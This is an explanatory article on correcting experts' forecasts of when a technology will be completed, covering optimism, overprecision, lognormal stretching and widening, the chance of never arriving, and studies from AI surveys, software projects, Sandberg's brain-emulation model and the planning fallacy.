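# Correcting expert forecasts of when a technology will be completed: optimism, overconfidence and the width of the distribution

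## What a completion-date forecast says and how it can be wrong

Governments, companies and research funders often have to plan around technologies that do not exist yet, and their best information about timing is frequently the judgement of people who work in the field. These experts may give a year, a range of years or a set of probabilities. The dates can be too early or too late, and the ranges can be too narrow, which is a separate error. Psychologists, statisticians and project management researchers have measured both errors in past forecasts and used the measurements to adjust new ones. This is harder to do for artificial intelligence (AI), because few long-range forecasts about it can be checked yet.

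At the start of 2027, an expert might say that a technology will take 8 years to complete, and that she is 90% sure it will take between 5 and 12.8 years.

### The parts of the forecast

Her three numbers are quantiles of a completion-date distribution, which gives the probability that the technology will be complete by any given date. A quantile is the time by which that probability reaches a stated level. Her 5% quantile is 5 years and her 95% quantile is 12.8 years, so her 90% range runs from 5 to 12.8 years. Her 50% quantile, the median, is 8 years, which means she thinks completion is as likely before the start of 2035 as after it.

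An unexplained "8 years" might not be a median, though. *Health Opportunity Costs*, an elicitation study with clinicians and health-policy experts, asked for the mode, the single most likely value, because researchers generally think experts can report it more easily than a median or a mean. The mean is the average of all possible values, weighted by probability. The three differ whenever overruns can be much larger than savings. Teaching slides from Simula, a Norwegian research laboratory, give the example of a shopping trip whose most likely cost is 50, median cost 60 and mean cost 65. Someone who budgets 50 for each of a hundred such trips should expect to come up 1,500 short.

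The expert's range is skewed the same way. It reaches 3 years below her median and 4.8 years above it, but it is even in ratios, since 8/5 and 12.8/8 both equal 1.6. If the logarithm of the time remaining follows a normal distribution (so the time itself is lognormal), her numbers determine the rest of the distribution, with a mode of about 7.4 years and a mean of about 8.3. The mean will move again when a correction changes the width. The width can be expressed as the log spread, which is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the time remaining. Here it is ln(1.6)/1.645, or about 0.29, where 1.645 is the number of standard deviations between the middle of a normal distribution and its 95% point.

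So far she has assumed that completion will come eventually. The never mass is the probability that it does not, or not within the period considered. Suppose she gives this a 10% chance and keeps her old numbers if the technology does arrive. Her median moves only from 8 to 8.3 years, but the chance of completion now levels off at 90%, so her forecast no longer has a 95% quantile or a finite mean. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) reports that 25% of the fellows of a scientific society for AI who answered a survey by Etzioni chose "never" for the arrival of superintelligence. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, offered respondents a "never" box beside a list of years that ran to 5000. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, excluded this possibility from their analysis by fitting curves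 that eventually rise to 100%, and warned that this is strictly incorrect for respondents who think the event may never happen.

Elicitation is the use of a structured procedure to obtain such a distribution from a person. O'Hagan, Buck and colleagues, in *Uncertain Judgements*, describe it as extracting expert knowledge about an unknown quantity and expressing it as a probability distribution. Morgan, in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, adds that it is not a low-cost alternative to doing the science. Two kinds of question about dates are common. A fixed-years question asks for the probability of completion by each of several given years; the expert above would answer 78% for ten years. A fixed-probabilities question asks when the chance of completion will reach each of several given levels; her answers for 5%, 50% and 95% are 5, 8 and 12.8 years. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025),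 in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, gave each form to half of their respondents because the wording shifts the dates people give.

Forecasting three points on the curve is worth the extra effort over forecasting a single date. Zhang and colleagues describe a close call in which a forecaster gives a high probability that something will happen by 7 July, it happens on 14 July, and the forecast scores badly although it was nearly right. A whole distribution gives a probability for every date, so a week's difference worsens the score only slightly.

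### Why corrections apply to the time remaining

The quantity to correct is the time from the forecast to completion. A stretch factor does this by multiplying every forecast duration by the same number. A factor of 1.5 turns 8 years into 12 and moves the expert's median from the start of 2035 to the start of 2039. Multiplying the year 2035 itself by 1.5 would be meaningless, because calendar years are counted from a point unrelated to the technology. Errors also grow with the length of the forecast, and a two-year error is large for a one-year forecast but small for a thirty-year one. Expressing errors as ratios puts them on the same scale, and correcting a duration by a ratio can never move the completion date to before the day of the forecast.

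Calendar dates can also hide large changes of opinion. Grace and colleagues asked when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which they call high-level machine intelligence. The combined forecast put the 50% point at 2061 in the 2016 survey and at 2060 in the 2022 survey. The date barely moved, but the time remaining fell by nearly a fifth, from about 45 years to about 37.

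### A wrong centre and a wrong width

Optimism here means a systematic tendency to give dates that are too early, and pessimism means the opposite. An expert who dreads a technology but consistently dates it too early is therefore optimistic. Overprecision means giving ranges that are too narrow, wherever they are centred. The term comes from *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008), which found that psychologists had used "overconfidence" for three things: overrating one's own performance, overrating oneself relative to others, and being too certain of one's beliefs. About 64% of the empirical studies it counted dealt with overrated performance and only 31% with excessive certainty. Much of the evidence that people are "overconfident" therefore has no direct bearing on the width of their ranges.

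Four invented forecasts show how the faults combine. Suppose that among technologies that look like the expert's, half take less than 12 years and 90% take between 4 and 36, and that the times again follow a lognormal distribution. A forecaster who knew only this would forecast those same numbers. The table compares the four invented forecasts with that one, with all times in years.

| Forecast | Median | 90% range | Outcomes inside the range | Outcomes before the stated median |
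|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early and narrow | 8 | 5 to 12.8 | 44% | 27% |
| Early and wide | 8 | 2 to 32 | 93% | 27% |
| Late and narrow | 18 | 11.3 to 28.8 | 44% | 73% |
| Well centred but narrow | 12 | 7.5 to 19.2 | 52% | 50% |

The expert gave the early, narrow forecast. Moving its centre to the right place while keeping the ratio of 1.6 raises the share of outcomes inside the range only from 44% to 52%, so in this invented example her range misses outcomes mainly because it is too narrow. Widening the range to 2 to 32 years without moving its centre captures slightly more outcomes than it should, but leaves the median four years too early. The late, narrow forecast captures exactly the same share of outcomes as the early one, and the two can be told apart only by whether more outcomes fall before the range or after it.

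A narrow range can thus go with an error in either direction, as forecasts of two epidemics show. In *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, experts gave ranges meant to contain the outcome 75% of the time, but on average fewer than half of the outcomes fell inside them. Deaths and infections were higher than most of the forecasts. In the 2014 Ebola outbreak, which the same study uses for comparison, the outcomes were milder than experts had predicted, and the ranges were again too narrow. People don't always underestimate durations, either. Moore and Healy cite experiments in which people overestimated how long short tasks would take.

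### Why one outcome is not enough

Coverage is the share of stated ranges that contain the true value, as in the fourth column of the table. Calibration is a broader concept, meaning that stated probabilities match the frequencies observed over many forecasts, so that things given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, stress that calibration depends on both forecasts and outcomes. Sharpness, their term for how concentrated a forecast is, depends on the forecast alone. A narrow range is therefore not a fault in itself, and among calibrated forecasters the one with the narrowest ranges is the most useful.

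They describe a check that separates the two faults. For each finished case, it takes the probability that the forecaster gave to completion by the actual completion date. If the expert's technology takes 14 years, that value is 0.975. Over many calibrated forecasts, these values spread evenly between 0 and 1. They shift towards 1 if the forecasts are too early, shift towards 0 if they are too late, and cluster at both ends if the ranges are too narrow. An even spread is necessary for good forecasting but does not prove it. Gneiting and colleagues simulated a forecaster who hands each job at random to one of three students. One student always aims too high, another always aims too low, and the third gives forecasts that are centred but too wide. Over 10,000 forecasts, the values looked almost perfectly even, though every forecast was faulty. A record that mixes several kinds of expert could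 also show an even spread despite faulty forecasts.

One outcome is not enough to show whether or how an expert's forecasts are wrong. Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating Uncertainty* points out that a single event can only refute a probability of 0% or 100%. If an expert gives a median of 8 years and a 90% range from 5 to 12.8, and the technology takes 14, she has missed, and her forecast gave only a 2.5% chance of its taking longer than that. But a calibrated expert misses one 90% range in ten, and this may have been the one. Even if her forecast was flawed, the outcome does not show whether the median was too early or the range too narrow. Her range would have included 14 years if she had moved the median to 12 and kept each end a factor of 1.6 from it, or if she had kept the median at 8 and widened the range to between 3.2 and 20.

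Ten outcomes are still too few to show reliably whether an expert's ranges are sound. Someone whose 90% ranges have exactly 90% coverage has a 26% chance of missing two or more times out of ten, while someone whose ranges really catch only 80% has a 38% chance of missing at most once. These figures assume independent cases, and ten technologies that one recession can delay together provide less information. Long forecasts are also slow to score. The expert's forecast is censored, meaning that it cannot yet be fully scored, until the technology arrives or her range ends in the last months of 2039. Falconer, Frank and colleagues (2022) explain in their review, *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions*, that analysts can correct an expert's new estimates with a model of her past errors, but not when there is little or no record of those errors. Any correction then has to come from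 other people's forecasts, and it matters whether those were forecasts of the same kind.

### Whose completion, and of what

People who forecast their own project know more about it than anyone else, but they also have a plan, a deadline and a wish to succeed. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) reports Kahneman and Tversky's finding that people underestimate how long planned actions will take. The same article tells of a team writing a school curriculum. A colleague asked the team's expert how long similar groups had needed from a comparable stage, and the ones he could recall finishing had taken seven to ten years. He had known this all along but mentioned it only when asked about other people's projects. Forecasters' wishes can also enter their estimates directly. *Better Decision Making in Drug Development Through Adoption of Formal Prior Elicitation* (2017) describes experts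 who, without careful guidance, stated the treatment effect they wanted to observe instead of the one they believed in.

An outsider who forecasts somebody else's project has less of this motive and less inside knowledge, but is still forecasting when one named team will finish one piece of work. A technology that anyone might complete arrives when the first effort succeeds. If five teams work independently, each with a median of 12 years and a 90% range of 4 to 36, the median time until the first one finishes is 5.6 years. Real teams share obstacles, so the actual reduction is smaller, but the technology can still arrive when an outsider expected it even if every team overruns its own plan. There may also be no team and no plan at all, which raises the probability that the technology is never completed. A stretch factor taken from finished projects measures how far teams overrun their plans,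 so applying it to technology dates requires further argument.

The last ambiguity is in the word "completed". Grace and colleagues call a task feasible for AI when one of the best-resourced laboratories could implement it in less than a year if it chose to. By that definition, a task can be feasible for months before anybody demonstrates it, or for decades if nobody attempts it. Deployment comes later still and also depends on cost, regulation and demand. Respondents may not distinguish these stages even when told to. In the preprint of the same survey, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suspected that some people had read a question about automating all occupations as one about adoption, although it said "Think feasibility, not adoption".

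Which of these events counts as completion can determine whether a forecast is scored as correct. Suppose the expert's technology becomes feasible after 8 years, a laboratory demonstrates it after 9, and it is in ordinary use after 14. Her range of 5 to 12.8 years includes the first two dates but not the third. If she meant feasibility and the scorer counts use, the scorer will record her forecast as optimistic, and a stretch factor computed from many such records will partly measure the time between feasibility and use.

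## What shifting and widening do to the median, the mean and the tails

An analyst who thinks an expert's forecast is too early can shift the distribution later, and one who thinks its range is too narrow can widen it. Analysts estimate the size of each correction from finished projects or past forecast errors. Making both corrections can raise the probability that a technology arrives within a few years, even though the median moves later.

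### The lognormal model

The expert in the earlier example has a median of 8 years and a 90% range from 5 to 12.8. If her forecast is lognormal, the median m = 8 and the log spread s = 0.286 describe it completely. Each quantile equals m·exp(zs), where z is the standard normal quantile for the same probability. At 95%, z is 1.645, so her 95th percentile is 8·exp(1.645 × 0.286) = 12.8 years.

Her mean is m·exp(s²/2), or 8.3 years. It exceeds the median because multiplying the median by a given factor adds more years than dividing by it removes. Halving 8 years removes 4 and doubling it adds 8, so if these were the only two outcomes and equally likely, the mean would be 10. The factor exp(s²/2) is the average of exp(sz) over the normal curve, found by integrating exp(sz − z²/2). That expression equals exp(s²/2) multiplied by exp(−(z − s)²/2). The second factor is the same normal curve with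 its centre moved from 0 to s, so the area under it is unchanged and the average is exp(s²/2). The standard deviation in years is the mean multiplied by √(exp(s²) − 1), or 2.4.

The gap between mean and median grows quickly with s. In *Why software projects take longer than you think*, Bernhardsson (2019) examined a set of software projects and found that the ratio of actual to estimated time had a median of exactly 1 but a mean of 1.81. He concluded that developers estimate the median well but the mean badly. An analyst correcting median estimates therefore needs the median ratio, because multiplying every estimate by 1.81 would make accurate medians too long.

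A stretch factor b adds ln b to every value on the logarithmic scale, which moves the whole curve without changing its shape. It multiplies the median, the mean and the standard deviation in years by b and does not change s. With b = 1.5, the expert's mean becomes 12.5 years and her 90% range lengthens from 7.8 to 11.7 years, but each end is still a factor of 1.6 from the median.

The analyst will rarely be sure how large the correction should be. Suppose the right factor has a median of b and a log spread of t, and that this uncertainty is independent of the expert's own. Multiplying the expert's forecast time by the factor adds their logarithms, and the variances of independent quantities add, so the new log spread is √(s² + t²). The new median is mb, and the new mean is mb·exp((s² + t²)/2).

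With b = 1 and t = 0.6, the analyst expects no bias in either direction but gives the expert a 25% chance of being wrong by more than a factor of two. The log spread rises to 0.665, and the 90% range runs from 2.7 to 23.9 years. The median stays at 8 years, but the mean rises to 10.0 because widening always multiplies it by exp(t²/2), which is 1.2 here. Nearly all of the new width comes from t. If the expert had named one date with certainty, the corrected log spread would still be 0.6. Adding all of t assumes that the expert's error is independent of the uncertainty in her range. If her range already allows for some of her own tendency to err, that part is counted twice.

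The table compares the corrections, with times in years. In the last row, the correction adds a fixed four years instead of multiplying.

| Forecast | Median | Mean | 90% range | Chance within 4 years | Chance of more than 16 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The expert's own | 8 | 8.3 | 5 to 12.8 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Stretched (b = 1.5) | 12 | 12.5 | 7.5 to 19.2 | under 0.01% | 16% |
| Widened (t = 0.6) | 8 | 10.0 | 2.7 to 23.9 | 15% | 15% |
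| Stretched and widened | 12 | 15.0 | 4.0 to 35.8 | 5% | 33% |
| Four years added | 12 | 12.3 | 9 to 16.8 | 0% | 8% |

Adding four years produces the same median as stretching by 1.5, but the standard deviation stays at 2.4 years and the log spread falls to about 0.19. A forecast that was already too narrow becomes narrower relative to its length, and it now gives no chance of completion within four years. Adding a fixed number of years suits a delay of known length that progress cannot shorten, such as a compulsory two-year trial. It is a poor general correction for optimism, because errors grow with the length of the forecast.

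### Why early completion can become more likely

The expert gave a 0.8% chance of completion within 4 years. Stretching her forecast alone reduces that chance to almost zero, widening it alone raises the chance to 15%, and doing both raises it to 5%. The fully corrected forecast has a later median and a much later mean than hers, but its probability of completion within 4 years is about six times as high.

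Her curve and the corrected one cross at 5.9 years, where both give a 14% chance of completion. The corrected forecast gives a higher chance than hers for shorter deadlines and a lower chance for longer ones. If s′ is the new log spread, the crossing lies ln b/(s′ − s) of her standard deviations below her median on the logarithmic scale. A larger stretch factor b moves the crossing further into the tail, where it matters less. With t at 0.6, the correction raises the chance of completion within 4 years if b is below about 2.5 and lowers it if b is above that. With b at 1.5, the correction raises that chance if t exceeds about 0.35.

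A regulator who needs 4 years to prepare could reasonably ignore a 0.8% chance that the technology will be completed sooner, and might feel even safer on hearing that experts in the field tend to be optimistic. If that chance is 5%, planning for early completion may be worthwhile. For a company that can fund the work for 16 years, the risk is late completion, and its chance of running out of money first rises from 0.8% to 33%.

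The mode, the single most likely time, barely changes under these corrections. In a lognormal distribution it is m·exp(−s²), which is 7.4 years for the expert and 7.7 after both corrections. The median moves by 4 years but the mode by only about 4 months, because widening makes the mode earlier by almost as much as stretching makes it later. Only a quarter of the corrected probability lies before the mode.

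Real forecasts can be at least as skewed. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, describes a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, an author of the scenario *AI 2027*. The forecast is a distribution for when AI will be able to match the best human specialists in nearly every kind of mental work. It peaks in 2028, but Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord points out that summarising this as "4 years" would lead most people to think of roughly 3 to 5 years. The summary would also leave out a 10% chance of arrival within 1 year and a 10% chance of a wait of more than 25 years.

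### If the distribution is not lognormal

The correction raises the chance of early completion whether or not the distribution is lognormal. The expert put 5% on completion within 5 years, so she put at most 5% on completion within 4 years, whatever the shape of her distribution. The corrected forecast puts 5% on completion within 4 years. Any correction that moves the 5% quantile earlier must raise the chance of completion by that earlier date, unless the original forecast already put its full 5% by then.

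The size of the change depends on the shape of the distribution. The log-logistic and log-Cauchy distributions can also match the medians and 90% ranges in the table exactly, but the log-logistic has somewhat heavier tails than the lognormal, and the log-Cauchy has extremely heavy tails.

| Shape | Within 4 years, expert's own | Within 4 years, both corrections | Within 1 year, both | More than 100 years, both | Mean, both |
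|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | 0.8% | 4.9% | 0.01% | 0.07% | 15.0 |
| Log-logistic | 1.3% | 4.9% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 15.2 |
| Log-Cauchy | 3.4% | 5.0% | 2.2% | 2.6% | infinite |

The corrected chance of completion within 4 years is nearly the same for all three distributions, because 4 years is close to the 5% quantile they share. The correction multiplies that chance by more than six with the lognormal but only by about one and a half with the log-Cauchy, because the expert's own forecast already contained more early probability with the log-Cauchy. The chances of completion within 1 year, or only after a century, differ between the distributions by factors of tens or hundreds, so asking an expert for three quantiles and fitting a curve reveals very little about these outcomes.

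A model fitted to real project data can have an infinite mean. The logarithms of Bernhardsson's software ratios did not quite follow a normal distribution, which he attributed to projects having different spreads. He therefore treated the spread as uncertain, which turns the normal distribution into a Student's t distribution with heavier tails. In the fitted model, the median ratio was still 1, but one project in a hundred would overrun its estimate by a factor of 32 or more, one in ten thousand would overrun by a factor of 55 million or more, and the mean ratio was infinite.

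Bernhardsson's calculation is useful mainly as a warning about means. The median and the middle of the range come from the bulk of the data, but the mean can depend on a part of the tail that no dataset reaches. No one has observed a project overrun by a factor of 55 million. Bernhardsson calls his model "a big if", and he used a single dataset he found online, after removing the smallest tasks. His model lets the spread vary, and an analyst who is unsure about the value of t is in the same position and should expect heavier tails than the lognormal formula gives.

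Tests on activity durations in several kinds of project also support the lognormal. Trietsch and Baker (2011), in *PERT 21*, found it statistically plausible in every test they report, although some of the data first had to be corrected for early finishes that people had reported as on time. In a residential construction project, many activities had apparently taken exactly as long as estimated. Leaving those points out and adjusting for rounding raised the fitted log spread from 0.31 to 0.36, and the data, which had clearly failed the test before, passed easily. Raw records are therefore least reliable for early finishes, and an analyst who takes the records at face value can make the early tail too thin.

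Trietsch and Baker also give a rough standard for the width, measured by the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). The lowest value they found was about 0.37, the median was about 1 and the highest was above 2. For a lognormal distribution, coefficients of 0.37, 1 and 2 correspond to log spreads of about 0.36, 0.83 and 1.27. The expert's log spread of 0.29 is narrower than all of these, and the widened 0.665 falls between the lowest and the median. These figures come from activities inside projects, often of a familiar kind, so they don't show how wide a forecast of a new technology should be, but they do suggest that 0.29 may be too narrow.

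### When the technology may never arrive

A stretch factor changes how long completion takes but not the chance that it happens at all, which needs a separate number. Medical statisticians have the same problem because some patients never relapse, and they typically handle it with cure models. *The partly parametric and partly nonparametric additive risk model* gives the chance of still waiting at time t as 1 − π + πS(t), where π is the probability that the event ever happens and S(t) is the chance of still waiting at time t if it does. As t grows, S(t) falls to zero, so the chance of still waiting levels off at 1 − π, the probability that the event never happens (the never mass).

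Suppose the analyst also adds a 10% chance that the technology is never completed to the expert's stretched and widened forecast. To find a quantile of the new forecast, the analyst divides the required probability by 0.9 and looks up the result in the distribution from before this addition. The median moves from 12 to 13.2 years, and the 80% quantile is 27 years. The chance of completion within 4 years falls only from 4.9% to 4.4%.

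The mean changes much more. It equals the area under the curve that shows the chance of still waiting, and because this curve never drops below 10%, the area is infinite. The mean is therefore infinite if "never" counts as an infinite time, or undefined if it doesn't count as a time. Excluding the 10% restores the earlier mean of 15.0 years, but that figure assumes the technology will arrive, which somebody planning a budget may not be justified in assuming.

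Forecasters can avoid the difficulty by reporting quantiles together with the never mass. If they need an average, they can use a mean up to a horizon. Royston and Parmar (2013), in *Restricted mean survival time*, define this for clinical trials as the mean of min(T, t*), where T is the time to the event and t* is the chosen horizon, so any wait longer than t* counts as t*. This mean equals the area under the waiting curve from 0 to t*, and Royston and Parmar suggest reading it as a t*-year life expectancy. For the expert's corrected forecast with its never mass, the mean is 15.5 years with a 30-year horizon and 18.3 years with a 50-year horizon. It can't be interpreted without the horizon, since each year added to the horizon raises the mean by at least a tenth of a year.

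Data gathered over a limited time help little in choosing the probability that a technology is never completed. *Testing for Sufficient Follow‐Up in Survival Data With a Cure Fraction* explains that analysts cannot tell a cured patient from one whose event had not yet happened when the study ended. They look for a survival curve that has levelled off, and have to assume that the study lasted long enough to rule out a later fall. Likewise, a technology that is incomplete after 30 years might still be completed, in the long tail of a lognormal distribution, or might never be, and the data up to that point cannot distinguish the two.

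### Several necessary parts, or several routes

Many technologies need more than one thing to go right. If every part has to be ready, the technology is complete only when the last part is. For independent parts, the probability that all are ready by a given date is the product of their separate probabilities. *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation*, from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), gives the example of two tests that each have a 60% chance of finishing on time. The milestone that depends on both has a 36% chance, and a third such test lowers it to 22%. GAO also describes a Coast Guard ship on which 57 activities led into one key milestone. If 57 independent activities each had a 99% chance of being on time, the chance that all of them were on time would be 56%.

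Alternative routes have the opposite effect. If any one of several methods is enough, the technology is completed when the first method succeeds, and the chance that it is still incomplete at a given date is the product of the separate chances that each method has not yet succeeded.

The wider each part's distribution, the more it matters whether a technology needs all of its parts or only one. Suppose a technology has three independent parts, each with the expert's median of 8 years and her narrow log spread of 0.286. The median for the whole technology is 10.1 years if it needs all three parts and 6.3 years if it needs only one. Widening the log spread to 0.665 leaves each part's median at 8 years, but it moves the median for the whole technology 3.7 years later, to 13.8, if all three parts are needed, and 1.7 years earlier, to 4.6, if one is enough. With the wider spread, the chance of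 completion within 4 years is 0.3% in the first case and 38% in the second. An analyst therefore has to know how the technology's completion depends on its parts before correcting the forecast for each part.

PERT (the Project Evaluation and Review Technique), a scheduling method from the late 1950s, calculates a project's length from the expected lengths of its activities. When several necessary parts are done in parallel, this underestimates the project's expected length. The project finishes only when its last part does, and on average that is later than the latest of the parts' expected finish dates. *Bias in Pert Project Completion Time Calculations for a Real Network* describes an actual project in which the error was so large that a manager would have thought the chances of finishing on time were very good when they were very poor. Such errors occur when parallel paths have similar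 expected lengths and large variances.

People also tend to add up the medians of consecutive stages to estimate the total, which is a different mistake, because medians can't be added this way, unlike means. In Bernhardsson's example, three tasks each have a median of 1 week, with log spreads of 0.5, 1 and 2. The median of the total is 4.0 weeks instead of 3, and the mean is 10.2 weeks, of which the most uncertain task contributes 7.4.

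These figures all assume that the parts are independent, but real parts tend to run late together. Trietsch and Baker represent this with a bias factor that multiplies the duration of every activity in a project. If the factor and the activities are both lognormal, their log variances add, as s² and t² did above. When activities are independent, the relative width of the total shrinks towards zero as the number of activities grows, because delays and savings cancel, but with a shared factor it can't fall below the relative width of that factor.

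Trietsch and Baker tested PERT's assumptions on two families of real projects. In a family of nine, eight projects would have missed due dates that PERT gave a 90% chance of being met, mainly because the estimates were too early. In a family of five, PERT gave the actual total times cumulative probabilities of 0.09%, 0.7%, 39%, 83% and 99.7%. Three of the five are below 1% or above 99%, as happens when a distribution is too narrow. When Trietsch and Baker estimated the shared factor from the other projects in each family, the results became statistically plausible. The test covered only fourteen projects, though PERT's errors were large.

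Needing several parts also delays the median less when the parts share some of their uncertainty. If the three parts above have independent log spreads of 0.286 and share a factor with a log spread of 0.6, the median for completing all three is about 10 years, compared with 13.8 when the parts are fully independent. Each part is as uncertain as before, but the shared factor delays or speeds up all of them together, so waiting for the last one adds less time.

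### Sandberg's model of brain emulation

*Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) combines component dates, guessed widths and a probability that the technology never arrives to estimate when whole brain emulation might arrive. Whole brain emulation is a computer simulation that reproduces the function of an entire human brain, made by scanning one and working out how its circuits run. The Monte Carlo model draws a random value for every uncertain quantity, calculates the result, and repeats this 100,000 times.

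In each run, emulation arrives when the last of three conditions is met. The first is that computers are powerful enough to simulate a brain within a project's budget. Sandberg randomly drew the level of detail the simulation needs and a budget between a million and a billion dollars. He then fitted a curve to randomly resampled historical data on computing power per dollar to find when the budget would buy enough. The other two conditions are a technology for scanning a whole brain and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model. Serious research on both starts at the same random date within 30 years, so the dates when they are met are correlated, much as they are with a bias factor.

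He modelled the time from the start of research to successful scanning as a normal distribution with a mean of 10 years and a standard deviation of 10. For neuroscience, the condition he found hardest to estimate, he used a standard deviation of 30. He presents these widths as his own guesses and writes that readers should take the results "with a great deal of salt". He also doubts that anyone could make a better estimate for interpreting scans, because researchers will not know which finished projects it resembles until it is too late for the comparison to help.

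A normal distribution that wide includes negative durations, which Sandberg made positive by removing the minus sign. For scanning, this affects 16% of the draws and raises the mean duration from 10 years to 11.7. With the same centre and the 30-year standard deviation, 37% of draws would be negative, and removing the sign would raise the mean to 25.3 years and the median to about 21. Counting the negative values as zero would instead give a mean of 17.6. Widening the normal distribution therefore also lengthens the forecast duration, by an amount that depends on how negative values are handled. A lognormal model needs no such correction because its durations cannot be negative, and widening it leaves the median unchanged.

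Among the runs in which emulation arrived, it did so before 2053 in a quarter, before 2064 in half and before 2080 in three-quarters. It arrived before 2040 in only 2.4%. Hardware was the last condition to be met in 56% of scenarios, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. Measured from 2014, the quartiles are 39, 50 and 66 years, which for a lognormal distribution means a log spread of about 0.39. That is narrow for a technology that may be half a century away, and barely wider than the spread of the least variable activities in Trietsch and Baker's data. Part of the reason is that the model takes the latest of several independent completion times, which varies proportionally less than any one of them. For three equally uncertain lognormal times, the log spread of the latest is about three-quarters that of a single one.

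The quartiles leave out the 20% of runs in which computers never became powerful enough. With those runs included, the chance of emulation is 20% by 2053, 40% by 2064 and 60% by 2080, and the median falls in the early 2070s. The 20% covers only failures caused by insufficient computing power. Sandberg assumed that the problem of interpreting scans can be solved, because he saw no way to estimate the probability that it can't.

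This probability that the technology is never completed comes from the S-shaped curve he chose for computing, in which progress eventually stops and the cost of a calculation reaches a floor. The economist Robin Hanson objected on his blog, Overcoming Bias, to an earlier version of the paper, in which costs came close to the floor by about 2040. Hanson could accept that physical limits exist and that costs will fall more slowly. But he found it "crazy implausible" that they would soon stop falling for good, at a level far above the cost of computing in biological brains, which evolution does not seem to have come close to optimising. He also thought a budget that never grows seemed to imply an end to economic growth.

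The earlier version of Sandberg's forecast shows how misleading a date can be when it leaves out the chance that the technology never arrives. That version used an older dataset on computing, and the quartiles for successful runs were 2047, 2059 and 2074, five or six years earlier than in the later version. But computers never became good enough in 51% of runs. When every run is counted, the forecast has no median because the cumulative probability levels off at 49%. The chance of emulation by 2074 is 37%, whereas in the later version it passes 40% by 2064.

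In an appendix to the later version, Sandberg removed the floor by fitting a pure exponential, which eventually reaches any level of computing power, so hardware no longer rules emulation out. The quartiles moved to 2101, 2115 and 2129, although someone who agreed with Hanson might have expected earlier dates. They moved later because the exponential follows the slower long-run trend and misses the faster progress after 2000 that the S-shaped curve had picked up. Steeper exponentials would bring the dates forward again, but Sandberg warns that a modeller can obtain nearly any rate of progress by choosing where in the data to start the curve. The appendix does not settle Hanson's second point either, since budgets in the model still do not grow with the economy.

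Changing the curve moved the median from 50 years after 2014 to 101, a bigger shift than the spread of either version would suggest. The exponential version has a log spread of only about 0.21, and its first quartile is two decades later than the main version's third quartile. If an analyst gave the successful runs of both versions equal weight, the combined log spread would be about 0.47, and more than half of the variance would come from the difference between the two curves.

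## Experiments on early dates and narrow ranges

To choose a stretch factor and an amount of widening, an analyst needs forecasts with known outcomes. Psychologists can collect these quickly by asking students when they will finish an assignment, or by asking people for ranges around facts the researchers can look up. Most of these experiments use quiz questions or tasks that take a few weeks. The trials closest to technology forecasting measured how wide the ranges were, but had no outcomes to check them against.

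### Predicting one's own finish

Kahneman and Tversky introduced the term "planning fallacy" in the late 1970s. They argued that people base forecasts on their plan for the current task and give too little weight to how long similar tasks took, even when they know those tasks ran late. The term originally concerned time, but Lovallo and Kahneman later extended it to underestimated costs and risks and overestimated benefits.

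In 1994, Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked 37 psychology students how long they would need to finish their final theses. The average prediction was 33.9 days. The students' average estimates were 27.4 days if everything went as well as possible and 48.6 days if everything went as badly as possible. They took 55.5 days on average, about a week longer than the worst-case estimate. About 30% finished within the time they had predicted.

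Correcting a median forecast requires the median ratio of actual to predicted time, as with Bernhardsson's software projects. A rough calculation suggests that the ratio of the averages, 55.5/33.9 = 1.64, is too high. If the individual ratios were lognormal with a mean of 1.64, and 30% of them were below 1, their median would be about 1.37 and the standard deviation of their logarithms about 0.6. The calculation is rough because the ratio of two averages is not the average of the ratios.

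In a study published in 1995, Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked students for the dates by which they were 50%, 75% and 99% sure of finishing a personal academic project. Only 13% finished by their 50% date, 19% by their 75% date and 45% by their 99% date.

These three shares let us separate the error in the centre from the error in the width. If each student's forecast was lognormal, and we measure each actual time from the stated median in units of that student's log spread, the three stated dates lie at 0, 0.67 and 2.33 units. A normal distribution of actual times with a mean of 2.6 units and a standard deviation of 2.3 matches the first and last shares. It predicts 20% for the middle share, close to the observed 19%.

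On this reading, the students' forecasts were both too early and too narrow, and moving the dates later without widening the ranges would have left a large error. If an analyst had moved every student's dates late enough that half the students finished by their median date, only 61% would have finished by their 75% date and 84% by their 99% date. The ranges also needed to be 2.3 times as wide on the logarithmic scale.

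Applying both corrections to the expert who gave a median of 8 years would move her median to about 17 years and raise her log spread from 0.29 to 0.66. A study of student projects doesn't justify doing this to a technology forecast, because the projects were short and familiar and the students were forecasting their own work.

### Why observers err the other way

Buehler and his colleagues found that people are optimistic only about their own tasks. Observers predicting when somebody else will finish tend to give dates that are too late. A stretch factor taken from the student experiments would therefore make an observer's forecast worse. Suppose an observer predicts 8 years for a project that typically takes 6.7 years. Multiplying the forecast by 1.64 gives 13.1 years, nearly twice the typical time.

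An expert on a new technology fits neither role exactly. A project leader has a plan, as the students did, while someone forecasting a rival laboratory's progress has no such plan but may share the field's hopes for the technology. The experiments do not cover this intermediate case, so an analyst cannot assume even the direction of the error without records of forecasts by similar people.

Part of the optimism may also come from what people want others to think of them. Pezzo, Pezzo and Stone (2006) found that people who made their predictions anonymously showed no optimistic bias. If that holds for technology experts, a confidential survey should need less stretching than dates that company leaders have announced in public. Optimism may also depend on how distant a deadline seems. In three studies of group tasks, Sanna and colleagues (2005) found that people led to think of a deadline as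 far away made more optimistic predictions than people led to think of it as close. The experiments do not show whether the effect continues to grow when the date is actually decades away.

### Recalling past tasks and listing the parts

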